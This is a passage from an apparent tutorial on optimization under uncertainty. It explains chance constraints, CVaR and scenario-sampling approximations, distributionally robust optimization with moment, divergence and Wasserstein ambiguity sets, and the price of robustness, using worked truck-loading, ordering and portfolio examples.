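Suppose the coefficients a of a linear constraint aᵀx ≤ b are jointly normal with mean ā and covariance matrix Σ. Then aᵀx is normal with mean āᵀx and standard deviation √(xᵀΣx), and it stays within b with probability Φ((b − āᵀx)/√(xᵀΣx)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This probability is at least 1 − ε exactly when

āᵀx + z·√(xᵀΣx) ≤ b, with z chosen so that Φ(z) = 1 − ε.

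For ε below one half, z is positive and the constraint is conic quadratic. It has the same form as the robust counterpart for an ellipsoidal uncertainty set, with z in place of Ω.

Suppose a truck can carry 1,000 and the weights of the items are independent and normal with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. For a 1 percent risk of overloading, z is 2.326, so the carrier can load n items if 10n + 2.326 · 2√n ≤ 1,000, which allows at most 95. The nominal solution of 100 items overloads the truck half the time, while a carrier who assumed that every item weighed 12 would load only 83. The covariance matrix also accounts for errors with a common source. If every pair of weights has a correlation of 0.1, the limit drops to 86 items.

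This is an individual chance constraint, because it limits the risk for one truck. If each of 50 independent trucks has a 1 percent risk, at least one is overloaded on about 40 percent of days. A joint chance constraint requires all the constraints to hold together with probability 1 − ε. Dividing the permitted risk ε among the constraints guarantees this, since the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. For a joint risk of 1 percent, each truck gets a limit of 0.02 percent, z rises to 3.54, and the carrier loads 93 items per truck. The sum is nearly exact for independent trucks, but it overstates the joint risk if trucks tend to be overloaded on the same days, and the carrier then loads fewer items than it could.

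### Why most chance constraints are hard

Outside special cases, even checking whether a given plan satisfies a chance constraint can be difficult. Nemirovski and Shapiro cite Leonid Khachiyan's result that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute to high accuracy in reasonable time the probability of violating a linear constraint with many coefficients uniformly distributed in a box. Simulation gives an estimate, but its relative error is about 1/√(Nε) for N draws and a violation probability of ε, so small risks need very large samples. *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Choi, Deo and colleagues, 2026) used 10⁴/ε draws to check each plan, or a billion for a risk of 1 in 100,000.

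The other difficulty is that the feasible plans may not form a convex set. Suppose a utility can build backup capacity in the north and the south. In 4 percent of years the north needs 10 megawatts of backup, and in another 4 percent the south does. With a permitted risk of 5 percent, building 10 megawatts in either region is enough. But building 5 in each, the average of these two plans, fails in 8 percent of years. With many possible emergencies, the planner has to decide which ones to leave uncovered, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. The problem is NP-hard even if every constraint is linear.

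András Prékopa proved that the feasible set is convex for constraints of the form Ax ≥ ξ when ξ has a log-concave distribution, such as the normal or the uniform. But an efficient method also needs a probability that is easy to compute, and Nemirovski and Shapiro call the combination of convexity and easy computation a "rare commodity".

### Limiting the average of the worst outcomes

A planner can replace the chance constraint with a stricter condition that is convex. Let Z = g(x, ξ) be the amount by which a plan exceeds its limit, so that a negative Z means slack. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of Z at level ε is the average of Z over the worst ε share of outcomes. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev, whom Nemirovski and Shapiro credit with using it in this way, wrote it as a minimization:

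CVaR(Z) = min over t of { t + E[max(Z − t, 0)]/ε }.

If the plan violated its limit with a probability above ε, every outcome in the worst ε share would be a violation, and their average would be positive. Requiring CVaR(Z) ≤ 0 therefore guarantees the chance constraint. If g is convex in x, so is the new condition. With N equally likely outcomes and a linear g, it becomes a set of linear constraints:

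t + Σ sᵢ/(εN) ≤ 0, with sᵢ ≥ g(x, ξᵢ) − t and sᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

Nemirovski and Shapiro also showed that this is the tightest approximation of its type. The probability of a violation is the average of a step function that equals 1 when Z is positive and 0 otherwise. The step function is not convex, but for any t > 0 the function max(1 + Z/t, 0) is convex and never lies below it. If the average of this convex function is at most ε for some t, the probability of a violation is also at most ε. This condition is equivalent to the one on CVaR. No other convex, nondecreasing function that stays at or above the step function gives a tighter bound.

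For the truck, the average of the worst 1 percent of a normal distribution lies 2.665 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.326 for the chance constraint, so the carrier loads 94 items instead of 95. The loss can be much larger in other problems. *Tightening CVaR Approximations via Scenario-Wise Scaling for Chance-Constrained Programming* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) gives an example with two equally likely scenarios, of which a plan may fail one. Each unit of x₁ costs 2 and each unit of x₂ costs 1. The first scenario requires x₁ ≥ 1, and the second requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. The cheapest plan is x₂ = 1, which costs 1 and fails the first scenario by a full unit. The CVaR constraint allows this shortfall only if slack in the second scenario offsets it, which would take three extra units of x₂. Satisfying both scenarios with x₁ = 1 is cheaper, so the approximation gives a cost of 2, twice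 the true optimum.

Jiang and Chen's remedy is to multiply a scenario's constraint by a positive number, which doesn't change whether the constraint holds but does change how much its slack counts in the average. If they multiply the second scenario's constraint by 30, the plan needs only a tenth of a unit of slack and costs 1.10. Finding the best multipliers is itself NP-hard, so they use heuristics. On packing problems with 3,000 scenarios, scaling improved the objective by 1.4 percent on average over plain CVaR. An earlier method, ALSO-X#, achieved about the same improvement and was five to seven times faster. On portfolio problems, the average gain was 5.3 percent for scaling and 4.3 percent for ALSO-X#. The average gain from scaling reached 9 percent when the permitted risk was 30 percent. These figures treat the listed scenarios as the entire distribution, so they don't measure how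 often the plans would fail on new data.

If the uncertain coefficients are independent and have known distributions, an exponential function can replace max(1 + Z/t, 0). Nemirovski and Shapiro call the result the Bernstein approximation. It is looser in principle but often much easier to compute, because the expectation splits into one factor per coefficient, as in the bound for ellipsoids. Its size doesn't grow as ε shrinks.

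### Enforcing the constraint on samples

Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, developed a method that needs no formula for the distribution. In the scenario approach, the planner draws N independent outcomes and solves

maximize f(x) over x, subject to g(x, ξᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

The problem stays convex if g is convex in x and f is concave. An unlucky draw can lead to a plan that violates the constraint too often, so a guarantee contains two probabilities. With confidence 1 − β over the draw, the plan violates the constraint with probability at most ε.

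Suppose a carrier wants to hire the smallest truck that can carry a random load. Under the scenario approach, the truck's capacity equals the largest of N sampled loads. Its risk exceeds ε only if all N loads fall below the level that loads exceed with probability ε, which happens with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. For ε = β = 1 percent, this takes 459 samples. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, extended the calculation to convex problems with d decision variables:

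P(risk of the plan > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, with the sum over i from 0 to d − 1.

No better bound can hold for all convex problems, because some attain it exactly. A simpler sufficient sample size is

N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + d).

For a risk of 0.1 percent, a confidence of 99 percent and one decision variable, Choi and colleagues calculate that this formula requires 11,211 samples. The exact bound requires only 4,603.

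The number of variables, d, matters because the optimizer uses the samples to choose the plan. A plan fixed before any samples were drawn, with risk above ε, would pass all N tests with probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ, however many variables it has. An optimized plan passes all N tests by construction, often with no slack in several of them. Campi and Garatti use the fact that there are at most d samples whose individual removal would change the solution. If we draw N + 1 samples and leave one out at random, the plan based on the others can violate the missing sample only if that sample is one of those d. The average risk is therefore at most d/(N + 1), and keeping this bound constant requires the number of samples to grow in proportion to d.

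For β = 1 in 100,000, the sample sizes are:

| Permitted risk ε | Plan fixed in advance | Optimized plan, 10 variables, exact bound | Optimized plan, 10 variables, simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 225 | 581 | 861 |
| 1% | 1,146 | 2,942 | 4,303 |
| 0.1% | 11,508 | 29,513 | 43,026 |

Earlier bounds required far more samples. Nemirovski and Shapiro calculated in 2006 that 200 variables with ε and β at 1 percent would take 285,063 samples, whereas the simple formula now gives 40,922. Even the exact bound can require more samples than necessary if only a few of them determine the solution. *Efficient Scenario Generation for Chance-constrained Economic Dispatch Considering Ambient Wind Conditions* (2023) mentions a power-scheduling problem with 864 variables in which only three to five samples determine the solution. With the same ε and β, the simple formula requires 173,722 samples for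 d = 864 but 1,922 for d = 5. To use the smaller number, the planner has to prove before drawing the samples that at most five of them can determine the solution.

*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) connects this guarantee with conformal prediction. For the carrier who hires a truck, both methods set the capacity at the largest observed load. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) applies the guarantee to control, using sampled constraints to make a data-driven controller more robust.

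### Letting some samples fail

The scenario approach usually produces plans that are safer than the planner required. With 459 sampled loads, the carrier's average risk is 1 in 460, about a fifth of the permitted 1 percent. If the loads are normally distributed, the truck's capacity is on average about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean load, although 2.33 would meet the 1 percent limit. Drawing more samples makes the plan even more conservative, because it has to satisfy all of them.

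Another approach requires the constraint to hold for most of the samples. Jiang and Chen trace this form of sample average approximation to Ruszczyński and to Luedtke and Ahmed. A variable zᵢ is 1 if the plan may violate the constraint in sample i and 0 otherwise, and the sum of the zᵢ may not exceed a chosen number k. The result is a mixed-integer program, which can take a very long time to solve.

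The permitted share of failures in the sample must be smaller than ε. Suppose the carrier draws 1,000 loads and ignores the ten largest, or 1 percent. The true risk then exceeds 1 percent in 58 percent of such samples. To be 99 percent confident, the carrier can ignore only the two largest loads. The average capacity is then about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the larger sample reduces the excess margin. Campi and Garatti prove in *Chance-constrained optimization via randomization* that a convex problem can also keep a feasibility guarantee after the planner discards some sampled constraints. The planner can discard samples by any convenient rule and so avoid the mixed-integer program.

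### Severe and rare violations

A probability limit ignores the size of a violation. If the utility puts its backup in the north, a shortfall of 1 megawatt in the south counts the same as a shortfall of 10. Since capacity costs money, the optimal plan provides none in the south. Optimization thus tends to make the permitted failures severe. CVaR accounts for their size, but it can still allow a large violation if the other worst outcomes have enough slack. For the scenario approach, *Worst‐Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* derives upper bounds on both the largest violation and the probability of a violation.

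The smaller ε is, the less evidence the data provide about the violations that matter. If the true risk is 1 percent, a thousand records contain ten failures on average, give or take three. If it is 1 in 10,000, they usually contain none. A planner who instead fits a distribution relies on its shape far from the mean, where there is little evidence. Suppose the carrier assumes a normal load, but the load follows a Student distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same mean and standard deviation. A plan designed for a 1 percent risk then has a risk of 1.5 percent. A plan designed for 0.1 percent has a risk of 0.6 percent, and one designed for 0.01 percent has a risk of 0.31 percent, about 31 times the intended level.

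Such small risks are common targets. Choi and colleagues cite failure probabilities below 1 in 10,000 for critical structures and default rates below 1 in 1,000 for banks. Their method enforces a tighter constraint on fewer samples. In a portfolio problem, it requires the loss in every sample to stay below the limit divided by a factor s > 1. For many distributions, the probability of exceeding a high level u falls roughly like exp(−c·uᵅ), where α is 2 for the normal and 1 for the exponential. Multiplying the level by s then changes the probability from p to about p^(sᵅ). So if the plan exceeds the tighter limit with probability ε^(1/sᵅ), it exceeds the real one with probability about ε. With s = 1.2 and α = 2, the number of samples required drops from 11,211 to 1,359.

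The guarantee holds only in the limit as ε goes to zero. At ε = 0.1 percent, the tighter constraint in this example has a permitted risk of 0.83 percent, and for a normal variable with mean zero the real risk is then 0.20 percent, twice the target. Here the simple sample-size formula is loose enough to make up for this excess risk. In tests on a portfolio and a column design, with risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 and milder scaling than in this example, the plans stayed below the permitted risk at a slightly worse objective value. In a third test problem, the classical approach found no feasible solution in any of 100 runs at the smallest risk. But α was known for the test distributions, while a planner with real data has to estimate it from a few extreme observations. The theory also excludes distributions with power-law tails.

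### Every distribution in a family

A planner who doesn't trust a single distribution can require the chance constraint to hold for every distribution in an ambiguity set. El Ghaoui, Oks and Oustry (2003) and Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2006) studied such constraints for all distributions with known bounds on moments such as means and covariances. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, count both studies among the origins of the modern field.

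A planner who knows only the mean and covariance matrix needs a margin of 9.95 standard deviations to limit the risk to 1 percent, the same as for the truck with uncorrelated weights. The least favourable distribution puts the total that far above its mean with probability 1 percent and 0.1 standard deviations below it otherwise. The worst-case CVaR is equally far above the mean, so the CVaR approximation is exact here. Jiang and Chen report that, with suitable scaling, it can also be exact for joint constraints over such families of distributions.

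Ben-Tal and Nemirovski use a different family, in which the coefficients are independent and stay within known limits. They show how further knowledge about each coefficient changes the margin. For the truck and a 1 percent risk, this gives:

| What the carrier knows about the weights | Margin for 100 items | Items on a truck that carries 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, normal, mean 10, standard deviation 2 | 46.5 | 95 |
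| Independent, between 8 and 12, symmetric around 10, large errors no likelier than small ones | 35.0 | 96 |
| Independent, between 8 and 12, mean 10 | 60.7 | 94 |
| Independent, between 8 and 12, mean between 9.9 and 10.1 | 70.7 | 93 |
| Uncorrelated, mean 10, standard deviation 2 | 199 | 81 |

An uncertain mean matters more as the number of items grows. An error of 0.1 in the mean adds 10 to the margin for 100 items but 1,000 for 10,000 items. Random variation in 10,000 items requires a margin of only 607.

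A carrier who knows only the mean and standard deviation of an item's weight loads 81 items, fewer than the 83 that are certain to be safe if no item can weigh more than 12. The limit is lower because it also protects against distributions that have the same mean and standard deviation but include impossibly heavy items. Kuhn and colleagues make the same criticism of ambiguity sets based on moments, since very different distributions can have the same mean and covariance.

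## Protection against a wrong probability distribution

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) extends worst-case protection from single parameter values to whole probability distributions. The planner chooses an ambiguity set 𝒫, any member of which might be the true distribution, and solves

maximize over x: min { E_P[f(x, ξ)] : P in 𝒫 }.

If the ambiguity set 𝒫 contains a single distribution, the problem is a stochastic program. If 𝒫 contains every distribution on an uncertainty set U, the least favourable one puts all its probability on the worst value in U, and the problem becomes a robust counterpart. Most ambiguity sets lie between these extremes.

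Kuhn and colleagues connect this criterion with a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds red and blue balls in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. Judging each bet by its lowest expected value can explain this preference, whereas no single probability of drawing red from the second urn can.

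### Ordering with only a mean and a variance

Herbert Scarf pioneered the approach in a 1958 study of ordering. His seller knows the mean μ and standard deviation σ of demand and nothing else. Sales can be written as

min(x, D) = (x + D − |x − D|) / 2.

The average of |x − D| is at most the square root of the average of (x − D)², which is √(σ² + (x − μ)²). Expected sales are therefore at least

(x + μ − √(σ² + (x − μ)²)) / 2.

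Some distribution attains this bound, namely one in which demand misses the order by the same amount in every outcome. With a selling price p and a purchase price c, the best guarantee comes from ordering

x = μ + (σ/2) · (√((p − c)/c) − √(c/(p − c))),

and the guaranteed expected profit is (p − c)μ − σ√(c(p − c)), as long as this is positive.

In the ordering problem, μ is 60, σ is 32.7, p is 10 and c is 2. Scarf's rule gives an order of about 84.5 units, which guarantees an expected profit of at least 349.4 under any demand distribution with that mean and variance. Under the actual distribution, with demand equally likely to be 20, 60 or 100, this order earns 379.3 on average. An order of 100 earns 400 on average but guarantees only 341.8. Scarf's rule therefore lowers average profit by 20.7 and raises the guarantee by 7.6.

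The least favourable distribution for the order of 84.5 has a demand of 43.7 with probability 80 percent and 125.3 with probability 20 percent. It belongs to the ambiguity set because it has the required mean and variance, although it does not resemble the seller's three demands. The set excludes every distribution whose mean is 61, however closely it resembles past sales. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, find it odd to assume that a planner knows certain moments exactly and nothing else, since planners usually have either a list of observations or no data at all. Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye had already relaxed the assumption in 2010 by letting the mean and covariance vary within limits.

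### Changing the weights of observed outcomes

A planner with data can instead consider all distributions close to the observed frequencies. One measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ),

where qⱼ is the observed share of outcome j and pⱼ its probability under another distribution. The ambiguity set contains every p with a divergence of at most r. It belongs to a family of divergence sets that Aharon Ben-Tal, Dick den Hertog and colleagues studied in 2013. They showed how to choose r so that the set is a statistical confidence region. For three possible outcomes and N observations, r = 5.99/(2N) gives a confidence of about 95 percent.

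Suppose the seller has 24 records, in which each of the three demands occurs eight times. The radius r is then 0.125. For small orders, the worst-case distribution in the set gives a demand of 100 a probability above 20 percent, the level at which another unit breaks even. For larger orders it doesn't, so the seller stops at 64.6 units, with a guaranteed expected profit of 249.2. With 48 records in the same proportions, r falls to 0.062. The worst-case probability of a demand of 100 stays just above 20 percent even for an order of 100, so the seller orders 100, as under sample average approximation (SAA).

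The distributions in a Kullback-Leibler set can weight the observed outcomes differently but cannot include new ones. If no customer has ever wanted 70 units, every distribution in the set gives that demand a probability of zero. A continuous distribution has infinite divergence from a finite list of observations. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) therefore point out in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* that the set never contains the true distribution if that distribution is continuous, however large the radius.

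Swapping p and q in the formula gives a divergence known as Burg entropy, which does allow unseen outcomes. Up to 1 − e⁻ʳ of the probability can move to them, which is 4.9 percent for r = 0.05. This limit is the same for a demand of 101 as for a demand of a million, provided the planner lists both as possible. Gao and Kleywegt object that the divergence does not account for how extreme an outcome is.

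They show the problem with three versions of a photograph. The first is the true image. The second was recorded by a camera that loses contrast, so its dark pixels are a little too light and its light pixels a little too dark. The third is almost entirely black. The divergence from the recorded image, calculated from the share of pixels at each of 256 grey levels, is 5.05 for the true image and only 2.33 for the black one. Any set around the recorded image that is large enough to contain the true image therefore also contains the black one. The divergence compares the shares at each grey level separately, so it doesn't matter whether a pixel has moved by one level or by two hundred.

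### Moving probability at a cost

The Wasserstein distance takes such movements into account. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the minimum cost of turning one pile of dirt into another. The cost of moving probability is the amount moved times the distance. To turn the seller's demand distribution into one with demands of 20, 60 and 94, one third of the probability must move by 6 units, so the distance is 2. In the photograph example, the Wasserstein distance from the recorded image is 30.7 for the true image and 84.0 for the black image.

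A Wasserstein ambiguity set contains every distribution within distance ε of the N observations. Unlike a Kullback-Leibler set, it includes continuous distributions and distributions that give probability to outcomes nobody has observed. It excludes distributions that put much probability far from the data. With ε = 5, for example, at most 5 percent of the probability can move by 100 units.

Finding the worst distribution in this set looks like a problem with infinitely many variables, but duality reduces it to a much smaller one. Each observation ξᵢ starts with probability 1/N, and an imagined opponent may spread this probability over other values as long as the average distance moved is at most ε. Suppose we charge the opponent a price λ ≥ 0 per unit of distance and refund λε. Since the permitted moves cost at most λε, adding the charge and subtracting the refund cannot raise the expected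 value of any permitted distribution. The opponent's best response to this price is to move each observation to a single value, the one that minimizes f plus the charge. For every λ, the worst-case value is therefore at least

(1/N) Σ min over ξ of { f(x, ξ) + λ‖ξ − ξᵢ‖ } − λε.

The highest such bound over all λ equals the worst-case value. Gao and Kleywegt prove this under very general conditions, which mainly require that f not jump upward in the limit as ξ approaches a value. The planner can then maximize over x and λ together.

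Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that the worst-case value can be computed with a finite convex program if f is the minimum of finitely many functions that are convex in ξ. With linear functions and a suitable measure of distance, the program is linear. The seller's profit, min(10x, 10D) − 2x, has this form. Earlier methods for Wasserstein sets relied on global search, which was slow and could miss the optimum.

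The seller's results under the different ambiguity sets are:

| Ambiguity set | Order | Guaranteed expected profit | Profit if the three demands are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 60, standard deviation 32.7 | 84.5 | 349.4 | 379.3 |
| Kullback-Leibler, 24 records | 64.6 | 249.2 | 352.8 |
| Kullback-Leibler, 48 records | 100 | 285.5 | 400 |
| Wasserstein, ε = 5 | 100 | 350 | 400 |

The guarantees are not directly comparable, because the sets express different beliefs about what could be wrong.

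### When DRO is the same as a penalty

The Wasserstein guarantee of 350 is exactly 10ε below the sample average. Profit falls by at most 10 for each unit by which demand falls, so moving probability by an average distance of ε lowers expected profit by at most 10ε. For small ε, this loss is the same for every order of at least 20 units, so the best order does not change. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn credit Vishal Gupta with observing that ordering problems have this property, and suggest that it may explain why SAA does surprisingly well in these problems.

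The general result applies when f is concave in ξ and ξ can take any value. The worst-case value is then

(1/N) Σ f(x, ξᵢ) − ε · L(x),

where L(x) is the steepest slope of f with respect to ξ. If L depends on the decision, the penalty changes the choice. For a portfolio with weights w and return wᵀξ, the steepest slope under ordinary Euclidean distance is the length of w, √(Σ wᵢ²). This length is 1 when all the money is in one asset and 0.71 when the investor divides it equally between two.

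Suppose an investor who may not sell short wants the highest expected return and estimates that one asset will return one percentage point more than another. Without a penalty, the investor puts all the money into the first asset. With ε = 2 percentage points, the best weights are 69 and 31 percent, and with ε = 5 they are 57 and 43. As ε grows, the portfolio approaches equal weights. The equally weighted portfolio, which did well in the tests of DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, is therefore the robust choice for an investor who has almost no trust in the data.

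Divergence sets lead to a penalty on variability. The derivation is simplest if the set limits the chi-square divergence, Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²/qᵢ, to at most ρ. Let f̄ be the average of the observed values fᵢ and s their standard deviation. Replacing the weights q by p changes the expected value by

Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)(fᵢ − f̄) ≥ −√ρ · s,

by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. For small ρ, some choice of weights attains this bound, so the worst-case value is the average minus √ρ · s. Near the data, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is about half the chi-square divergence, so the penalty becomes roughly √(2r) · s.

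For an order of 100, the seller's profits of 0, 400 and 800 have a standard deviation of 326.6. With 48 records, the formula gives a guarantee of 284.6, close to the exact 285.5. For an order of 60, the standard deviation of profit is only 188.6, so a large enough Kullback-Leibler set leads the seller to order less.

Machine learning uses similar penalties, called regularization, to keep models from fitting noise. The equivalence shows what such a penalty protects against, and it lets a planner solve some DRO problems with ordinary software. It is not always exact, because limits on the possible data, such as the fact that demand can't be negative, can reduce the worst-case loss for some decisions more than for others.

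### The radius that a guarantee requires

If the ambiguity set contains the true distribution, the true expected value of the chosen decision cannot be lower than its worst-case value. To guarantee a forecast with confidence 1 − β, it is therefore enough to make the set large enough to contain the truth with that probability. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that for large N the following radius suffices:

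ε = (ln(c₁/β) / (c₂N))^(1/max(m, 2)).

Here m is the number of uncertain quantities, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on m and on how quickly extreme outcomes become unlikely. The case m = 2 needs a slightly different formula. The result holds for any finite sample size, but it requires independent observations and a distribution whose tails fall off faster than exponentially.

Halving the radius takes four times as many observations with one uncertain quantity, 1,024 times as many with ten, and about a million times as many with twenty. Choosing the points more cleverly would not help, because they have to fill a space whose volume grows exponentially with the number of uncertain quantities, m. The 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues cites a result that even the best N points cannot approach a continuous distribution in m dimensions faster than N^(−1/m).

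A planner rarely needs to know the whole distribution. In the portfolio problem with a linear objective, the forecast for weights w is the sample average return minus ε‖w‖. This forecast does not exceed the true expected return of any portfolio if the average of the observed returns lies within ε of the true expected returns. For m uncorrelated assets with standard deviation σ, the distance between these averages and the true expected returns is typically about σ√(m/N) after N observations. Halving the radius ε therefore takes four times as much data, regardless of the number of assets.

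Later work extends this reasoning to other objectives. Jose Blanchet, Yang Kang and Karthyek Murthy (2019) and Rui Gao (2023) chose the radius for the optimization problem at hand and did not require the set to contain the true distribution. Gao's finite-sample guarantee needs a radius of order 1/√N, apart from factors that reflect how varied the possible decisions are. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that a set fitted to one problem may not protect the solution of another. A planner who uses the same data for many decisions may therefore still want a set that contains the true distribution.

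### The sense in which DRO is optimal

These guarantees show that DRO can produce safe forecasts, but another method might produce equally safe ones that are less pessimistic. Bart Van Parys, Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn examine this possibility in *From Data to Decisions* (2017). They consider methods that use data to forecast each decision's expected value and then choose the decision with the highest forecast. A method disappoints if the chosen decision's true expected value is below its forecast. They require the probability of disappointment to fall at least as fast as e^(−rN) as the number of observations N grows, whatever the true distribution.

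Among all methods that meet this requirement, DRO gives the highest forecasts in the limit of many observations. Its ambiguity set contains every p with Σ qⱼ ln(qⱼ/pⱼ) ≤ r, where q is the vector of observed frequencies. This Burg-entropy form of the divergence allows for outcomes that have not yet occurred.

Large deviations theory explains why. If the true distribution is p, the probability of observing frequencies close to q falls roughly like e^(−N·Σ qⱼ ln(qⱼ/pⱼ)). If p lies outside the set around the data, this probability is small enough to satisfy the requirement. If a rival method forecasts a higher value than the worst case in the set, some p inside the set gives the decision a lower value than the forecast. Under that p, the probability of the misleading data falls more slowly than e^(−rN), so the rival method violates the requirement.

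The basic theorem assumes independent observations, finitely many possible outcomes and forecasts that vary continuously with the observed frequencies. It proves optimality only for the forecast, so another method may still choose decisions with a higher true value. The radius r stays fixed as data accumulate, because the theorem requires the risk of an overstated forecast to fall exponentially instead of staying at, say, 5 percent. If r is 0.05 and the seller has unlimited data showing the three demands equally often, the seller still forecasts only about 298 for an order that earns 400. The theorem therefore strongly supports DRO when overstated forecasts must become extremely rare, but gives little reason to use it when the planner mainly wants a high average result.

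### A portfolio test on fresh data

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tested out-of-sample performance with ten simulated assets. Each return was the sum of a common factor and a factor specific to the asset, both normally distributed. Expected return rose from 3 percent for the first asset to 30 percent for the tenth, and risk rose with it. The investor wanted a high expected return but also disliked large losses, giving the average loss in the worst 20 percent of outcomes ten times the weight of the expected return. They simulated 200 samples each of 30, 300 and 3,000 observations. Because they knew the true distribution, they could calculate the exact value of every portfolio.

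As the Wasserstein radius rose from zero, the portfolio's average true value first improved and then worsened at all three sample sizes. The best radius was close to the point at which the forecast became almost always safe. The true values are unknown in practice, so the authors also chose the radius by holding back a fifth of the data. The resulting portfolios still tended to do better than those from SAA, whose forecasts were too optimistic, especially in small samples.

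The best radius shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N. From 30 to 3,000 observations, it fell by about 90 percent, whereas the radius in their theorem would fall by only 37 percent. This supports the later results that a useful set can be much smaller than one that contains the true distribution.

A further test made SAA's forecast safer by subtracting a constant chosen by resampling the data. The corrected forecasts met the target reliability of 90 or 75 percent quite closely, while the DRO forecasts were safe more often than required. A reliable forecast is therefore possible without DRO, but in this test DRO also led to a different and usually better portfolio. However, the simulation used a single market in which the distribution of returns never changed.

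### Implausible worst cases

A DRO decision protects against the least favourable distribution in the set, which may be implausible. Gao and Kleywegt cite evidence that orders based on Scarf's two-point distribution do poorly under more likely demand distributions. The worst case in a Wasserstein set is closer to the data. When it exists, it can be built by moving each observation to a single new value, except for one observation whose probability may be split between two values.

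Sometimes no worst-case distribution exists. Suppose every recorded demand is 99 and a firm pays a penalty of 1 for each unit of demand above 100. The opponent can move a probability of ε/k by a distance of k, which produces an expected penalty of ε(k − 1)/k. This approaches ε as k grows but never reaches it, so the opponent can always do better by choosing a larger demand with a smaller probability. If the penalty grew with the square of the excess, the worst-case expected penalty would be infinite for any positive radius. It stays finite if the radius limits the square of the distance moved.

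An absurd worst case can still lead to a good decision. In the seller's Wasserstein problem, the worst case lowers the value of every reasonable order by the same amount, so it does not change the seller's choice. The planner should therefore judge a set by both the distributions it contains and the decisions it leads to.

If the decisions are too cautious, extra knowledge can rule out the distributions that make them so. Suppose Scarf's seller also knows that demand never exceeds 100. An order of 100 then always covers demand, so expected sales equal the mean demand of 60 under every distribution in the set. The guaranteed expected profit is 600 − 200 = 400, which is also the most that any order can achieve under the actual distribution. The limit on demand rules out the demand of 125.3, which moves the order from 84.5 to 100 and raises the guarantee by 50.6.

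Knowing that parts of the data are independent can help in a similar way. In 2023, Lotfi Chaouach, Tom Oomen and Dimitris Boskos gave each independent component of the data its own limit on how far probability can move. Each limit then depends on the dimension of its component instead of the dimension of the whole problem. With ten independent quantities, halving the limits takes four times as much data instead of 1,024 times as much.

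Papagoudis and Boskos divide the range of outcomes into regions and limit the movement of probability out of each one. An ordinary Wasserstein set limits only the total movement, so it includes distributions in which all of the movement comes from the region that matters most for the decision. With many observations, such a concentrated error is improbable because estimation error is usually spread across all regions.

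They tested this by locating two fire stations, each serving its own part of a long, narrow city, to minimize the average distance to incidents in that part. They simulated 100 datasets of 100 incidents and sized both kinds of ambiguity set to contain the true distribution with 70 percent confidence. The ordinary set had a total budget of 0.319, while the three regional budgets were 0.100, 0.195 and 0.109. The regional budgets add up to more, but they prevent the opponent from using the whole budget in one region. The regional set gave a location with a lower expected distance under the true distribution than the ordinary set did in 93 percent of trials for one station and 68 percent for the other.

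These percentages count wins and do not show how large the savings were. The test also compares two DRO methods, so it provides no evidence that either does better than SAA. To set the budgets, the authors assumed that the true distribution was a mixture of three known uniform distributions with weights close to one third. Most planners know far less than that. The authors have not yet proved a finite-sample guarantee for the regional sets, and they leave open how best to choose the regions.

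## The price of robustness and how to lower it

The price of robustness is the objective value that a planner gives up for protection. The planner can measure it without knowing the true parameters, by comparing the protected plan with the nominal optimum under the same estimates. But the planner wants to know the loss in true expected value, which is the nominal solution's average objective value under the true distribution minus the protected plan's.

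The two measures agree if the objective is known exactly and both plans are feasible. If the objective is estimated, the comparison with the nominal optimum overstates the price, because the optimizer's curse inflates the nominal optimum more than it inflates the value of a plan that relies less on the estimates. Suppose the investor with 25 assets, ten years of monthly data and a best possible Sharpe ratio of 0.20 puts only 16 percent of the computed amount into each risky asset and keeps the rest in the safe one. This gives up 70 percent of the portfolio's estimated value. Under the true distribution, however, it raises the average value from well below that of the safe asset to slightly above it, so the true price is negative.

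The price of robustness looks even larger if the planner compares the nominal optimum with the guaranteed value of the protected plan. Tsang and Shehadeh (2024) point out in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity* that decisions from distributionally robust optimization (DRO) often perform better than their worst-case value. They add that the field has no generally accepted measure of conservatism. Some authors judge it by the size of the ambiguity set and others by the optimal value of the model.

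### Bertsimas and Sim's experiments

Bertsimas and Sim tested their budget of uncertainty on three problems, including a knapsack problem in which a planner chooses the most valuable selection from 200 items without exceeding a weight limit of 4,000. The planner knows the values exactly, but each weight may be off by up to 10 percent.

| Budget Γ | Bound on the probability of exceeding the limit | Value of the selection | Loss against the nominal optimum |
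|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 44.9% | 5,585 | 0.13% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.54% |
| 82 | 0.0000005% | 5,408 | 3.29% |
| 200 | 0 | 5,283 | 5.53% |

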